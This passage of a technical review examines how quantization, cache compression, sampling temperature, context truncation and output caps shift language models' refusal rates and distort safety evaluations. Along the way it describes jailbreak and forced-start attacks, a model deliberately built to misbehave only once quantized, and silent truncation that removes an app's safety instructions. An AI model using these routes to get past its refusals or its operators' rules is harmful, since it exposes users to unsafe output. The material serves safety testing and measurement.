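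Researchers can often find a "refusal direction", a pattern in a model's internal activity that separates requests it refuses from requests it answers. This direction did not help identify the dangerous copies, because in every AWQ and GPTQ copy it was at least 97% similar to the original's, even where refusals had collapsed. The wording of the refusals was more useful, as the dangerous copies opened their refusals in more varied ways. An index built from four features of this wording flagged all nine dangerous copies and one borderline case, and cleared 23 of the 45. But Kadadekar tuned the index on these same copies, so it is not yet known how well it works on new ones.

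Quality measures can also miss the effects of changes to other parts of the serving path. In *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou quantized the key-value cache, where the engine keeps its intermediate results for the text so far, but not the weights. They tested eleven models of 3.8 to 72 billion parameters. In one setting, Mistral-7B lost 15.2% of its refusals while its perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text, rose by only 3%.

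*Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, a 2026 preprint, reports refusal rates on 320 harmful requests. With a 4-bit cache, Llama-3.1-8B's rate went from 65.3% to 65.0% and DeepSeek-7B's from 51.9% to 49.7%. With a 2-bit cache, the rates fell to 34.7% and 16.6%, respectively. DeepSeek's overall rate changed little at 4 bits, but more of its individual responses changed. It answered about 22 of the 166 requests it had previously refused, so it must have refused about 15 that it had previously answered.

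### Two shifts in opposite directions

When a model refuses less after quantization, the particular rounding error might be the cause, or the model might react the same way to any disturbance of that size. Kaya designed a study to separate these explanations and registered the main tests before collecting the data for them. The study compared BF16 versions of Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B with their 8-bit and 4-bit copies, using greedy decoding.

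In the forced-start test, Kaya supplied the first eight tokens of a compliant reply to each of 562 harmful requests and measured how often the model continued with harmful content. In the free-start test, the model received 400 jailbreak prompts, which disguise a harmful request, and wrote the whole reply itself.

With a forced start, the 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5-3B produced harmful content for 24.2% of requests, against 18.0% for the original. The rates for the other two models did not change significantly. With a free start, the original Llama-3.2-3B complied with 45.0% of the jailbreak prompts and its 4-bit copy with 34.8%, a drop of 10.3 percentage points (95% interval 6.2 to 14.0). The original alone complied with 54 prompts, and the copy alone with 13.

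The Llama copy also refused 15.2% of harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, up from 9.5%, so it had not become better at recognizing harm. Its refusal rate on ordinary safe requests hardly changed.

The 8-bit copy served as a null build, a variant that should make no difference and so shows how much results vary anyway. It was almost exactly as likely as the original to write the original's own replies. But with a forced start, only 8%, 35% and 7% of its replies matched the original's word for word for the three models, respectively, and the judge's label changed on 9.6%, 10.1% and 3.0% of prompts. These label changes mostly canceled out, so the overall rates moved by only −1.2 to +0.7 points. A changed label on a single prompt is therefore no evidence that quantization weakened a model. It is more useful to compare the net shift in the overall rate with the null build's.

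The size of the Qwen2.5-3B result is uncertain. Kaya personally labeled 800 replies without knowing which copy had written them, and these labels gave a shift of 19.4 points (interval 6.0 to 33.4), compared with 6.2 from the judge. Replies were cut off at 128 tokens, many just as the model began to comply. The judge usually counted a reply as compliant only if it contained the harmful content itself, whereas Kaya counted any reply that had clearly begun to deliver it. The shift was in the same direction by both methods.

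### Which answers change

Many labels can change with little net effect because rounding mostly affects close decisions. *The Vulnerability Window* (2026) models this for reward models, which score answers and pick the better of two. If *m* is the original model's margin between the two answers and *σ* is the typical size of the disturbance from quantization, then

P(the choice changes) = Φ(−|*m*| / *σ*),

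where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A margin of half of *σ* gives a 31% chance of a change, a margin equal to *σ* gives 16%, and a margin of twice *σ* gives 2.3%. Across 30 combinations of model and quantization method, 89% to 100% of the changes fell within twice *σ*.

The same paper used Qwen2.5-7B as a judge, and a 4-bit copy decided differently from the original in 6.37% of cases. Of these changes, 96 were improvements and 94 were mistakes, so accuracy rose by 0.07 points. This matters for safety testing because the judges are often quantized too, as Kaya's 4-bit judge was.

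*The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (2026) found the same pattern in a 27-billion-parameter model. The original model gave its top answer a probability below 0.7 on 17.7% of the questions. These questions accounted for 97% to 99% of the changed answers in the two 8-bit copies and 89% of those in the 4-bit Q4_K_M copy. On the 19,233 questions where the original was at least 90% confident, neither 8-bit copy changed any answers, Q4_K_M changed four, and NVFP4, another 4-bit format, changed 28.

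A model that refuses by a wide margin should therefore be less likely to change its answer than one that refuses by a narrow margin. But the formula assumes that the disturbance averages zero and does not depend on the margin. Llama-3.2-3B had about four times as many changes in one direction as in the other, which such noise would not produce in a model that complied about half the time before quantization.

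### Why the number of bits did not predict the shift

To find out where the two shifts came from, Kaya built matched perturbations, which are copies whose weights differ from the originals by as much overall as the 4-bit copy's do, but in other patterns. In the earlier example, quantization changed a weight from 0.132 to 0.15, an error of +0.018. The mirror copy reverses the sign of every error, so this weight becomes 0.114. Three shuffled copies keep the same errors but move them to other weights in the group, and three more copies use random noise of the same overall size.

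The size of the disturbance alone does not explain why Llama refused more, since these copies did not all have that effect. The six shuffled and random copies moved Llama by an average of −1.1 points, compared with −10.3 for the real 4-bit copy, and Qwen2.5-3B by +0.4, compared with +6.2. The mirror copies moved the models in the opposite direction from the real ones, by +3.7 for Llama and −3.0 for Qwen2.5-3B. Neither mirror result is significant alone, but each differs clearly from the real copy's.

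Kaya also scaled the error to half and twice its real size. Llama's compliance fell by 5.8 and 17.8 points, respectively, while Qwen2.5-3B's rose by 2.7 and 10.7 points.

This nearly straight line suggests a simple explanation. Let *Eᵢ* be the error in weight *i*, and *gᵢ* the change in compliance per unit change in that weight. For small errors, the total shift in compliance is roughly the sum of *gᵢEᵢ* over all the weights. Random errors mostly cancel, reversing the sign of every error reverses the shift, and doubling every error doubles it. The number of bits determines the typical size of the errors, but how their signs line up with those of *gᵢ* depends on the rounding method.

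Kaya's results for different 4-bit methods fit this account:

| Format | Bits per weight | Qwen2.5-3B, forced start | Llama-3.2-3B, free start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit round-to-nearest | 8.50 | +0.7 | −1.3 |
| Q4_K_M | 5.00 | −1.2 | +2.5 |
| 4-bit round-to-nearest | 4.50 | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| AWQ | 4.50 | +4.8 | +1.0 |
| GPTQ | 4.50 | conversion failed | −5.2 |
| MXFP4 | 4.25 | −0.7 | −16.0 |

Three methods that store Llama at exactly 4.50 bits per weight changed its compliance by −10.3, −5.2 and +1.0 percentage points. At 5.00 bits, Q4_K_M did not change Qwen2.5-3B's compliance, while round-to-nearest in groups of 32 raised it by 4.1 points. Of the other methods' errors, GPTQ's was the most similar to round-to-nearest's (about 0.3, where 1 means the same pattern and 0 an unrelated one). GPTQ also changed Llama's compliance in the same direction as round-to-nearest, by half as much.

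General measures of damage did no better. MXFP4, a 4-bit floating-point format, reduced the likelihood of normal replies more than any other method but did not shift Qwen2.5-3B's safety results. In the Llama copy with half the error, the likelihood of normal replies had barely fallen, probably too little for a routine check to detect, but the rate of compliance with jailbreak prompts was already 5.8 points lower.

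Six random control copies per model give only a rough estimate of the spread. One of Llama's moved by −7.3 points and another by +6.5. The three shuffled Llama copies averaged −4.8, about half the real shift, so up to a third of Llama's change may not depend on the sign of the errors. All the tests used greedy decoding and one reply per prompt.

### Errors in the detector

Every refusal rate depends on a detector, which may be a list of phrases, another language model or a person. In *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) worked out how a detector can make refusal behavior appear to change when it has not.

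Let *p* be the true refusal rate, *s* the share of refusals that the detector catches, and *c* the share of other replies that it correctly leaves alone. The measured rate is *m* = *sp* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *p*). Writing 0 for the original model and 1 for the quantized copy, the measured change is

*m₁* − *m₀* = (*s₀* + *c₀* − 1)(*p₁* − *p₀*) + (*s₁* − *s₀*)*p₁* − (*c₁* − *c₀*)(1 − *p₁*).

The first term is the true change, reduced by the detector's errors. If the detector has the same error rates on both models, the other two terms are zero, so the measured change is too small but has the right sign. With *s* = 0.90 and *c* = 0.95, for example, a true fall from 60% to 50% appears as a fall of 8.5 points instead of 10.

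Now suppose the true rate stays at 60%, but the quantized copy phrases its refusals differently and the detector catches only 80% of them. The measured rate falls from 56% to 50%, so the tester would report a 6-point loss of safety that did not occur.

Abbas and colleagues tested eight models of 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters on 520 harmful requests. They compared FP16 with an 8-bit method, LLM.int8(), and a 4-bit method, NF4. Two people labeled 100 replies to check the refusal detectors. The first keyword list caught only a third of the refusals in this sample. One family of models wrote refusals with curly apostrophes, which the phrases on the list did not match, and the detector read only the first 200 characters, so it missed refusals that began later. The sample deliberately included such cases, but the list caught only 60% of the refusals outside them. A corrected version caught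 80%.

The corrected detector recorded a 4.7-point drop in refusals at 4 bits. After calibration to the human labels, the drop was 3.6 points, and harmful answers had risen by 2.6 points. So about 2.6 of the 4.7 points were harmful answers, 1.0 were replies that were neither refusals nor harmful, and 1.1 were refusals that the detector missed. WildGuard, a model trained to classify such replies, measured a 3.9-point rise in harmful answers.

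The 2.6-point increase is also more uncertain than its published interval of 1.7 to 3.5 suggests. The team assumed that, among replies given the same labels by the automatic detectors, people would call the same share harmful at both precisions. If that share were 2.6 points lower at 4 bits, the increase would disappear. The labeled sample is too small to rule this out, and the two annotators agreed only modestly before they settled their differences. Results also varied widely between models. Refusals of the same 520 requests fell by 18.5 points for SmolLM2-1.7B and rose by about a point for two other models.

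Compressing the key-value cache can mislead a keyword detector in the same way. *When Keywords Drop but Classifiers Hold* (2026) dropped part of the cache while Qwen2.5-3B handled long prompts. The refusal rate measured by keywords fell from 98.0% to 80.5%, but the rate measured by a trained classifier stayed close to 100%. With a 4-bit copy of the model, the keyword rate fell from 99.0% to 87.5% and the classifier rate from 99.5% to 97.0%.

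### An 8-bit method that depends on the batch

LLM.int8() and NF4 are both built into Hugging Face's transformers library. NF4 rounds only the model's weights, while LLM.int8() also rounds the activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes a user's request.

The other requests in a batch can slightly alter those numbers, as the earlier experiments showed. Suppose an activation is 0.4999 of a step in one batch and 0.5001 in another. Without rounding, the difference is usually too small to matter. Rounding to whole steps turns the activation into 0 in the first batch and 1 in the second.

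Abbas and colleagues tested six models on 500 multiple-choice questions and found that rearranging the batches changed 0.8% to 6.4% of the answers with LLM.int8(), compared with at most 0.6% in FP16 and 0.4% with NF4. Repeating the same arrangement changed no answers. Depending on the model, rearranging the batches changed 57% to 119% as many answers as moving from FP16 to 8 bits did. A tester who compares the two precisions using different batches could therefore attribute to rounding many changes that the batches caused.

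Padding, the filler that brings prompts in a batch to equal length, changed 2.2% to 5.6% of the 8-bit answers even when the model handled one question at a time. When the team kept the activations in FP16, the dependence on batches and padding fell to the level of the unquantized model. LLM.int8() also handles unusually large activations separately, and it uses the whole batch to select them. With that handling switched off, the dependence on batches remained in five of the six models, so rounding the activations is enough to cause it.

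Refusals also changed when the team shuffled the order of the 520 harmful requests for SmolLM2-1.7B. Only 4% of the model's 8-bit replies stayed identical, compared with 92% in FP16. The keyword label changed on 35 requests, 15 in one direction and 20 in the other. The overall effect of quantization was more stable, with refusals rising by 9.2 points in the original order and 10.0 in the shuffled one.

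### Why the studies disagree

The results conflict most for Llama 3.2 3B. Kadadekar found that the AWQ and GPTQ copies refused 22.7 and 20.9 percentage points less often than the original. Kaya's AWQ copy complied about as often as the original, and the GPTQ copy complied 5.2 points less often. The methods had the same names in both studies, but different programs made the copies and would have rounded the weights differently. If the shift depends on the exact pattern of rounding errors, two AWQ copies of the same model can behave differently.

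The choice of prompts also limits what a study can find. In Kaya's tests, the original Llama gave harmful answers to 6.4% of plain harmful requests with no forced start, and complied with 45.0% of the jailbreak prompts. On the plain requests, a quantized copy could improve by at most 6.4 points but could worsen by more than 90. On the jailbreak prompts, it could improve by up to 45 points or worsen by up to 55. Kadadekar's tests included many plain harmful requests, so they were more likely to reveal a loss of refusals than a gain.

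*The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment* (Prasad and Pal, 2026) reached a more reassuring conclusion from nine models and about 322,000 replies, which six other models judged. For seven of the nine models, the 4-bit AWQ copies had the same attack success rate as the originals or a lower one. The clearest exception was SmolLM3-3B, the least safe model to begin with, whose attack success rate rose from 18.5% to 36.0%. Prasad and Pal found that raising the temperature was a larger risk than quantization.

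SmolLM2-1.7B, from an earlier generation of the same family, also had the largest safety loss among the models Abbas and colleagues tested. But weak initial safety does not explain every failure. In Kadadekar's tests, the refusal rate of Llama 3.2 1B fell by 68 percentage points, so the original model must have refused at least 68% of the prompts.

Some results that look like a loss of safety are partly a loss of coherence. *Jagged Robustness* (Agnihotri, Xu and Vath, 2026) found that a 4-bit copy of Qwen3-1.7B fulfilled 77.6% of unsafe requests, up from 56.7%. But 42% of its replies to these requests were incoherent by a test for repeated phrases, up from 3%, so some of the replies that the judge counted as fulfilling a request may have been useless. The copy's score on a coding test also fell from 41.5% to 9.2%, so an ordinary quality check would have caught the problem.

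The larger Qwen3-4B stayed mostly coherent. Agnihotri and colleagues found that its 4-bit copy complied with 53.7% of requests that called for deception, compared with 42.7% for the original. The difference of 33 out of 300 prompts is unlikely to be due to chance. Compliance on SORRY-Bench, a set of unsafe requests, rose by 4.3 points, or 13 prompts, which could be due to chance. Kaya measured a similar rise of 3.8 points (interval 1.8 to 6.0) on SORRY-Bench for a later release of Qwen3-4B, so the small increase may be real. An AWQ copy of the Qwen3-4B that Agnihotri tested complied less often than the original, by 3.7 points.

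The safety of a quantization method varies between models even when human ratings are used to check the scoring. In *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability*, Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2025) used an automatic judge that agreed 92% of the time with five people trained in linguistics, who rated replies to 1,067 difficult prompts. For Llama-3.1-8B, the safest 4-bit method was QUIK, which protects the most important weights from rounding. The judge rated 93.3% of its replies safe, compared with 93.1% for the original model and 89.5% for AWQ. For Mistral-7B, AWQ was safer than QUIK, with 83.1% safe replies against 76.4%, while the original model had 84.8%.

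Several findings hold up across these differences. Most 8-bit copies stay close to the original's refusal rate, although individual answers change. The exception is SmolLM2-1.7B under LLM.int8(), which refused about 10 points more often. Q4_K_M moved refusal or compliance by less than 3 points in both Kaya's and Kadadekar's tests, but those tests covered few models and used different prompts. Copies at 2 bits are often much less safe. At 4 bits, safety does not consistently rise or fall. Neither a quality score nor the number of bits can replace a safety test of the particular copy. Someone can deliberately build a model that behaves well at full precision and badly once quantized.

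A copy with more bits is not always closer to the reference. *HindsightBench* (Jia, 2026) audited a model whose reference version used an 8-bit format. The main estimate held for a 4-bit AWQ copy but not for a copy run in 16-bit BF16. The same caution applies to gpt-oss-120b, whose reference weights are mostly 4-bit. None of the rounding experiments covers a model trained for low precision.

The models are also small. Those in Kadadekar's, Kaya's and Abbas's studies have from 135 million to about 7 billion parameters, and Kharinaev's largest has 8 billion. The 27-billion-parameter test counted changed decisions rather than refusals, and the experiments that reached 72 billion parameters quantized the cache. Large models may refuse more firmly, leaving fewer close decisions for rounding to change, but these experiments do not test that at the sizes commercial hosts serve.

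## Sampling settings, context limits and reasoning budgets

Kaya and Abbas and colleagues ran their quantization tests with greedy decoding, but many users get sampled replies. Kaya also tried sampling on the forced-start prompts. Two sampled runs of the same unquantized weights received different safety labels on 15.1% of prompts for Qwen2.5-3B and 18.9% for Llama-3.2-3B. When one of the two runs came from the 4-bit copy, the disagreement rose only to 18.1% and 19.4%. Most of the label changes therefore came from sampling rather than quantization.

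Hosts, apps and users choose sampling settings, and testers often choose different ones. Broadwater (2026) notes in *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* that safety benchmarks typically collect one reply per prompt, often at temperature 0. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* that Ollama's default temperature is 0.8. The same weights on the same chip can therefore behave differently in a test and on a user's laptop.

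### Temperature and top-p

At temperature *T*, a token *i* with score *zᵢ* gets the probability

*pᵢ* = exp(*zᵢ* / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*zⱼ* / *T*),

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The formula does not work at *T* = 0, so engines switch to greedy decoding there.

Suppose a user makes a harmful request and only three tokens could plausibly start the reply. "I" would begin "I can't help with that", while "Sure" and "Here" would begin an answer.

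| First token | Score | Temperature 0 | Temperature 0.7 | Temperature 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I" | 3 | 100% | 93.4% | 84.4% |
| "Sure" | 1 | 0% | 5.4% | 11.4% |
| "Here" | 0 | 0% | 1.3% | 4.2% |

The model never opens with a compliant word such as "Sure" at temperature 0. It does so in about one in 15 replies at 0.7 and about one in six at 1.0. A reply that starts this way can still turn into a refusal, but according to research Kaya cites, refusal depends mostly on the first few tokens.

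After top-p removes the unlikely tokens, the engine rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 100%. With top-p at 0.9 and temperature at 1.0, "I" alone falls short of 90%, so the engine also keeps "Sure" and drops "Here". The two remaining probabilities become 88.1% and 11.9%. At temperature 0.7, "I" exceeds 90%, so the engine keeps only that token. Two hosts can therefore both advertise a temperature of 0.7, yet the one that also sets top-p to 0.9 never gives a compliant opening, while the other gives one once in 15 replies.

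This example assumes the engine applies temperature before top-p. An engine that applied top-p first would keep "Sure" and sample it about 5% of the time. Many engines also offer top-k, which keeps a fixed number of the most probable tokens.

### How temperature and seeds change refusals

Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four models of 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered every request at four temperatures, with five random seeds at each, for a total of 70,080 replies. Another language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, labeled each reply as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. The table gives the percentage of requests whose five replies at a given temperature did not all get the same label.

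| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9 | 5.1 | 12.0 | 9.2 |
| 0.3 | 9.9 | 12.7 | 17.6 | 15.4 |
| 0.7 | 11.3 | 17.2 | 18.6 | 20.1 |
| 1.0 | 12.6 | 23.6 | 18.4 | 22.8 |

The seed should make no difference at temperature 0, so the variation in the first row comes from other sources. Rounding is probably one, since Qwen2.5 7B wrote identical text in all five greedy runs for only 154 requests (17.6%). The judge is another. Haiku ran at its default temperature of 1.0 and gave mixed labels to nine of those 154 requests.

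Some of the flips are also less serious because they only involve a change to or from a partial answer. Across all temperatures and seeds, 24.9% of requests changed label at least once, but the figure falls to 11.4% if partial answers count as refusals and to 17.8% if they count as compliance. The instability was concentrated in unclear cases. By Larsen's measure, 89% of 112 copyright requests were unstable, compared with 22% of 118 hacking requests and none of the 15 about self-harm.

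A higher temperature made the labels less stable but did not make the models more compliant on average. Full compliance was lowest at temperature 1.0, at 3.0% of replies. Larsen suspects that some of the replies at that setting were too incoherent to count as help.

Prasad and Pal found a similar split across six temperatures from 0 to 1.0. For vulnerable models, their measure of unstable decisions reached 53.0% at temperature 1.0, even where the average attack success rate changed only modestly. Quantization and temperature mostly did not reinforce each other. The paper's compounding index, which is positive when the two together do more damage than the sum of their separate effects, ranged from −0.195 to +0.045.

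Other experiments disagree about how temperature affects the average failure rate. Broadwater drew 100 replies per prompt, and the failure rate rose from about 5.5% at temperature 0 to 6.8% at 0.7 and 7.6% at 1.0. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports higher average harmfulness at 0.7 than at 0 for every Llama-based model, but no discernible effect for Mistral-based ones. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), in *The Great Pretender*, ran four jailbreak methods against five models of 1 to 70 billion parameters. Raising the target model's temperature from 0 to 1.0 changed attack success by at most 18 points, in no consistent direction. *Q-resafe* (2025) describes a case where lowering the temperature from 0.9 to 0.7 was enough to get past a model's refusal.

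The direction can vary because, under the formula, raising the temperature moves probability away from the most likely reply. Compliance becomes more common if that reply is a refusal and less common if it is a harmful answer. If the scores of "I" and "Sure" in the example were swapped, the model would never open with "I" at temperature 0 but would do so 11.4% of the time at 1.0. The average effect therefore depends on how many test prompts have a refusal as the most likely reply and how many have a harmful answer.

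Monteuuis and colleagues tested too few prompts to support their conclusion that papers need not report the target's temperature. They based it on finding that temperature did not change which attack looked strongest. But with ten prompts, a single changed result moves a run's score by ten points, so they could not have detected a shift like Broadwater's.

Their stronger finding is that raising the judge's temperature from 0 to 1.0 cut the measured attack success rates by 15 to 54 points. For one attack, Crescendo, the rate fell from 86% to 32%. They counted an attack as successful only if the judge called it harmful ten times in a row, and a judge that calls a reply harmful 90% of the time does so ten times in a row only 35% of the time. Two laboratories could therefore test the same served model and report very different success rates because they set the judge's temperature differently.

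### What one reply per prompt can miss

Suppose a model answers a certain request harmfully in 2% of its sampled replies. If the greedy reply is a refusal, repeating the greedy test will almost never reveal the problem. If each sampled reply is harmful with probability *p*, the chance of seeing at least one harmful reply among *K* independent samples is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*.

If a model gives a harmful reply 2% of the time (*p* = 0.02), one sample has a 2% chance of showing the problem, and fifty samples have a chance of 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%. A tester who wants a 95% chance needs 149 samples. Fifty clean replies do not prove much, because a model with a harmful rate of 5.8% would produce them about one time in twenty.

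Broadwater's main comparison used 100 samples per prompt at temperature 0, 50 at 0.5 and 20 at 0.8, on the reasoning that failures show up sooner at high temperatures. But 20 samples have only about a one-in-three chance of catching a failure that occurs in 2% of replies, and the most samples went to temperature 0, where replies vary least.

Larsen recommends at least three samples per prompt. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single reply matched the majority label of five replies 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1.0, where three samples raised agreement to 94.8%. Three samples per prompt is a reasonable minimum for estimating an average refusal rate, but it does not help find rare failures. If a request draws a harmful reply once in fifty tries, its majority label is "refusal", and a single reply will match that label 98% of the time.

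Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured how much greedy testing misses. They sent 313 harmful requests, with no jailbreak wording, to five models. For each request, each model gave one greedy reply and 10,000 sampled replies at temperature 1.0. The table shows the percentage of requests that drew at least one reply that an automatic judge scored as harmful.

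| Model | One greedy reply | 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6 | 99.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6 | 74.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6 | 63.9 |
| Phi-4 | 1.0 | 27.1 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3 | 17.9 |

Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Phi-4 looked almost equally safe under greedy decoding but differed widely in safety under repeated sampling. A popular service can quickly receive 10,000 similar requests, even though few individuals will ask the same question that many times. Angell and colleagues point out that if one reply in a million is harmful, a service that handles a million requests a day will produce about one harmful reply a day.

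Errors by the judge also add up over 10,000 replies. If a judge wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000, a perfectly safe model would appear to give at least one harmful reply to about 63% of the requests. The judge's real error rate is probably much lower, since it flagged nothing for 82% of the requests to Olmo 3 7B. The judge could still make more mistakes on one model's wording than on another's.

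In a smaller experiment, Nguyen and colleagues found that the measured failure rate depended heavily on the judge. Llama 2 7B, a model from 2023, refused all 50 harmful requests in their single-reply baseline. They then sent each unchanged request 100 times at Ollama's default temperature. When they counted any reply without a refusal phrase as a failure, the model failed on 100% of the requests. The rate was 50% with a stricter judge, Qwen3-30B, and about 42% in an informal reading by hand. Some of the replies that passed the phrase check were incoherent. Even 42% is far above the baseline rate of zero. However, the researchers left on the repetition penalty that hurt Ollama's math scores in the engine comparison, and it may have affected these replies too.

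Some prompts need far fewer samples to produce a harmful reply. In one example from *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), the greedy reply to a prompt was safe, but 3 of 16 sampled replies were harmful.

Drawing thousands of replies per prompt takes a lot of compute, so Angell and colleagues also tested importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activity so that it writes harmful replies more often, sample from this altered version, and correct for the change. If the altered version is 50 times as likely as the original to write a particular harmful reply, that reply counts as one fiftieth of a reply. For most requests, 1,000 of these samples gave about the same estimate as 10,000 ordinary ones. The method requires access to the weights, so outsiders cannot use it on a closed endpoint.

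Angell and colleagues also found that harmless-looking rewording of a request could change the probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude. A precise estimate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to the probability for another. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) uses the estimates for a set of test queries to predict the worst case among many more queries. This works only to the extent that the test queries resemble the ones users will send.

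### When a conversation is longer than the window

An endpoint's context limit, or window, usually covers both the prompt and the reply. Longer windows need more memory, which gives hosts a reason to offer shorter ones than the model's maker does. Li and colleagues found that window length varies between hosts of the same model, and they allow for endpoints whose real limit differs from the published one. They treat a host as unusable for a task if its window is too short for the request.

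A host can reject a request that is too long with an error that the app's developer can act on. Silent truncation is worse, because the host removes part of the prompt and the model answers as if nothing were missing. Suppose an app's prompt opens with 600 tokens of instructions, including a rule against recommending doses of medicine, and later messages bring the prompt to 5,000 tokens. A host with a 4,096-token window that keeps only the most recent text removes at least the first 904 tokens, including all the instructions, and the user still sees an ordinary reply.

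Ollama's *Context length* page, for example, gives a default window of 4k tokens on computers with less than 24 GiB of graphics memory, 32k with 24 to 48 GiB, and 256k above that. The same command can therefore give someone testing a model on a large workstation a window 64 times as large as someone running it on a laptop gets. The page also recommends at least 64,000 tokens for agents, web search and coding tools, which is more than two of its three defaults provide. Ollama's FAQ gives the default as 4,096 tokens and doesn't mention graphics memory.

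Earlier versions of Ollama had an even smaller default context window. In the thread *OLLAMA and max_tokens etc*, on the forum of the agent toolkit CrewAI, a user posted a server log from December 2024 in which Ollama had cut a 2,527-token prompt to 2,048 tokens, guaranteeing only that the first four would be kept. The model never received the other 479. If the cut started right after those four, it removed opening instructions. The user had tried to fix the problem by setting "max_tokens" to 8,192, but that setting usually limits the length of the reply, and it left the window unchanged. An answer in another thread, *How to get CrewAI to properly use Ollama models*, describes the same 2,048-token limit and raises it to 32,768 for Qwen2.5-3B to summarize a text of more than 12,000 tokens.

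FAUN.dev's *Silent Truncation*, part of a course on Ollama, explains that the software drops the oldest messages first, keeps the system prompt where it can, and sends the app no error. Keeping the system prompt protects the app's rules better than a plain cut does, but dropping old messages can still remove facts that matter for safety. In the ibuprofen conversation, the model might keep the app's instructions but lose the user's earlier remark about taking blood thinners.

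A short context window can also make a model look safer in testing than it is for users. In one attack, Nguyen and colleagues placed twenty examples of harmful questions and answers before the real request. They ran Llama 2 and Vicuna with a 2,048-token window, which leaves about 100 tokens for each example. If the examples were longer than that, the models received a weaker attack than the researchers designed. A host with a long window would pass the whole attack to the model.

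The evidence on whether refusals weaken in long conversations is thin. The notes in *Long context* quote a report by Chroma, which tested 18 models and found them less reliable as the input grew longer, but that result concerns the quality of answers rather than refusals. The cache experiment with Qwen2.5-3B in the previous section did involve harmful requests and long prompts, and a trained classifier counted nearly all the replies as refusals. However, one 3-billion-parameter model is weak evidence about agents that work through hundreds of thousands of tokens.

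### Output caps and reasoning effort

An output cap is the maximum number of tokens the engine will generate for one reply. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, changed only this setting while running Qwen3-8B on GSM8K. The model scored 0.08% with a cap of 8 tokens, 51.55% with 256, 92.04% with 512 and 93.18% with 1,024. The cap cut off 59.2% of replies at 256 tokens and 0.2% at 1,024.

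The right cap depends on whether the model reasons before answering. Verma ran the same model with its thinking mode on and a cap of 256 tokens. The reasoning used up all the tokens, so no reply reached an answer, and the score was 8.4%. A host that applies one cap to all its models could therefore make a reasoning model look incapable while a simpler model works normally.

Temperature affects how often a model reaches its length limit. *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that a 2-bit copy of Qwen3-32B answered correctly 60.6% of the time with greedy decoding and 65.0% at temperature 0.6. At the higher temperature, replies stuck in a loop fell from 28.8% to 18.0%, and replies that hit the length limit fell from 26.2% to 13.2%. Replies still averaged 7,325 tokens, and Ollama's smallest default context window would hold little more than half of that. Greedy decoding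 gives testers repeatable results, but it can cause failures that users of the recommended settings would see less often. Such a heavily compressed copy probably loops more than the original.

Safety tests tend to use short caps on reply length. Abbas and colleagues stopped each reply at 64 tokens (roughly 50 words), Kaya at 128 and Larsen at 512. In Kaya's forced-start test, 85% of the replies from the 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5-3B reached the cap. The automatic judge disagreed with the human labels on 27.9% of the replies that the cap cut off, but on only 12.9% of those that ended on their own. When Kaya tripled the cap on 150 prompts, the 4-bit Qwen2.5-3B's shift toward harmful replies grew from 4.0 to 6.0 points, and Llama-3.2-3B's drop in compliance with jailbreak prompts stayed at 10.7 points. The short cap did not create either effect, but it made individual replies harder to score.

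A cap on output tokens can raise or lower a reasoning model's safety score. A reply cut off mid-reasoning contains no refusal, so a scorer that searches for refusal phrases may count it as compliance, while a judge that looks for harmful content may count it as safe. Larsen's results for Qwen3 8B may include such cases, because Larsen used the model's default chat template, which normally turns thinking on, and a 512-token cap leaves little room for both reasoning and an answer.

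Unlike a cap, reasoning effort does not cut the model off partway. It clearly affects capability, since gpt-oss-120b's scores on GPQA Diamond differ by 13 points between low and high effort, but its effect on safety is much less certain. With more reasoning, a model might recognize that a request is harmful, or it might produce a justification for helping. Larsen, Nguyen and colleagues, and Angell and colleagues all left reasoning effort out of their experiments, so their refusal rates don't show which happens more often.

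## Audits of public endpoints

Pape, Cooper and their colleagues could change one setting at a time because they ran the models on their own machines. A customer of a commercial host can only send prompts to the endpoint and read the replies. Some auditors therefore compare the endpoint's test scores with those of a reference they trust, and others compare the text of the replies.

### gpt-oss-120b at eleven hosts

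In August 2025, Artificial Analysis tested gpt-oss-120b at eleven hosts on the 30 problems of the AIME 2025 math competition, running the whole set 32 times per host at high reasoning effort. Willison (2025), in *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers*, reported the median scores and, on 20 August, the revised ones. The last column below comes from a newer index in Artificial Analysis' *gpt-oss-120b (High) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis*. It gives each host's accuracy in November 2026 as a percentage of a reference copy's accuracy.

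| Host | AIME 2025, first run (%) | AIME 2025, 20 August 2025 (%) | Accuracy index, November 2026 (% of reference) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock | 83.3 | 80.0 | 104 |
| Microsoft Azure | 80.0 | 93.3 | 97 |
| Google Vertex | not listed | 83.3 | 78 |
| Groq | 86.7 | 93.3 | 90 |
| Parasail | 90.0 | 90.0 | 97 |
| Together AI | 93.3 | 93.3 | 81 |
| Cerebras | 93.3 | 93.3 | 92 |
| Novita | 93.3 | 93.3 | 93 |
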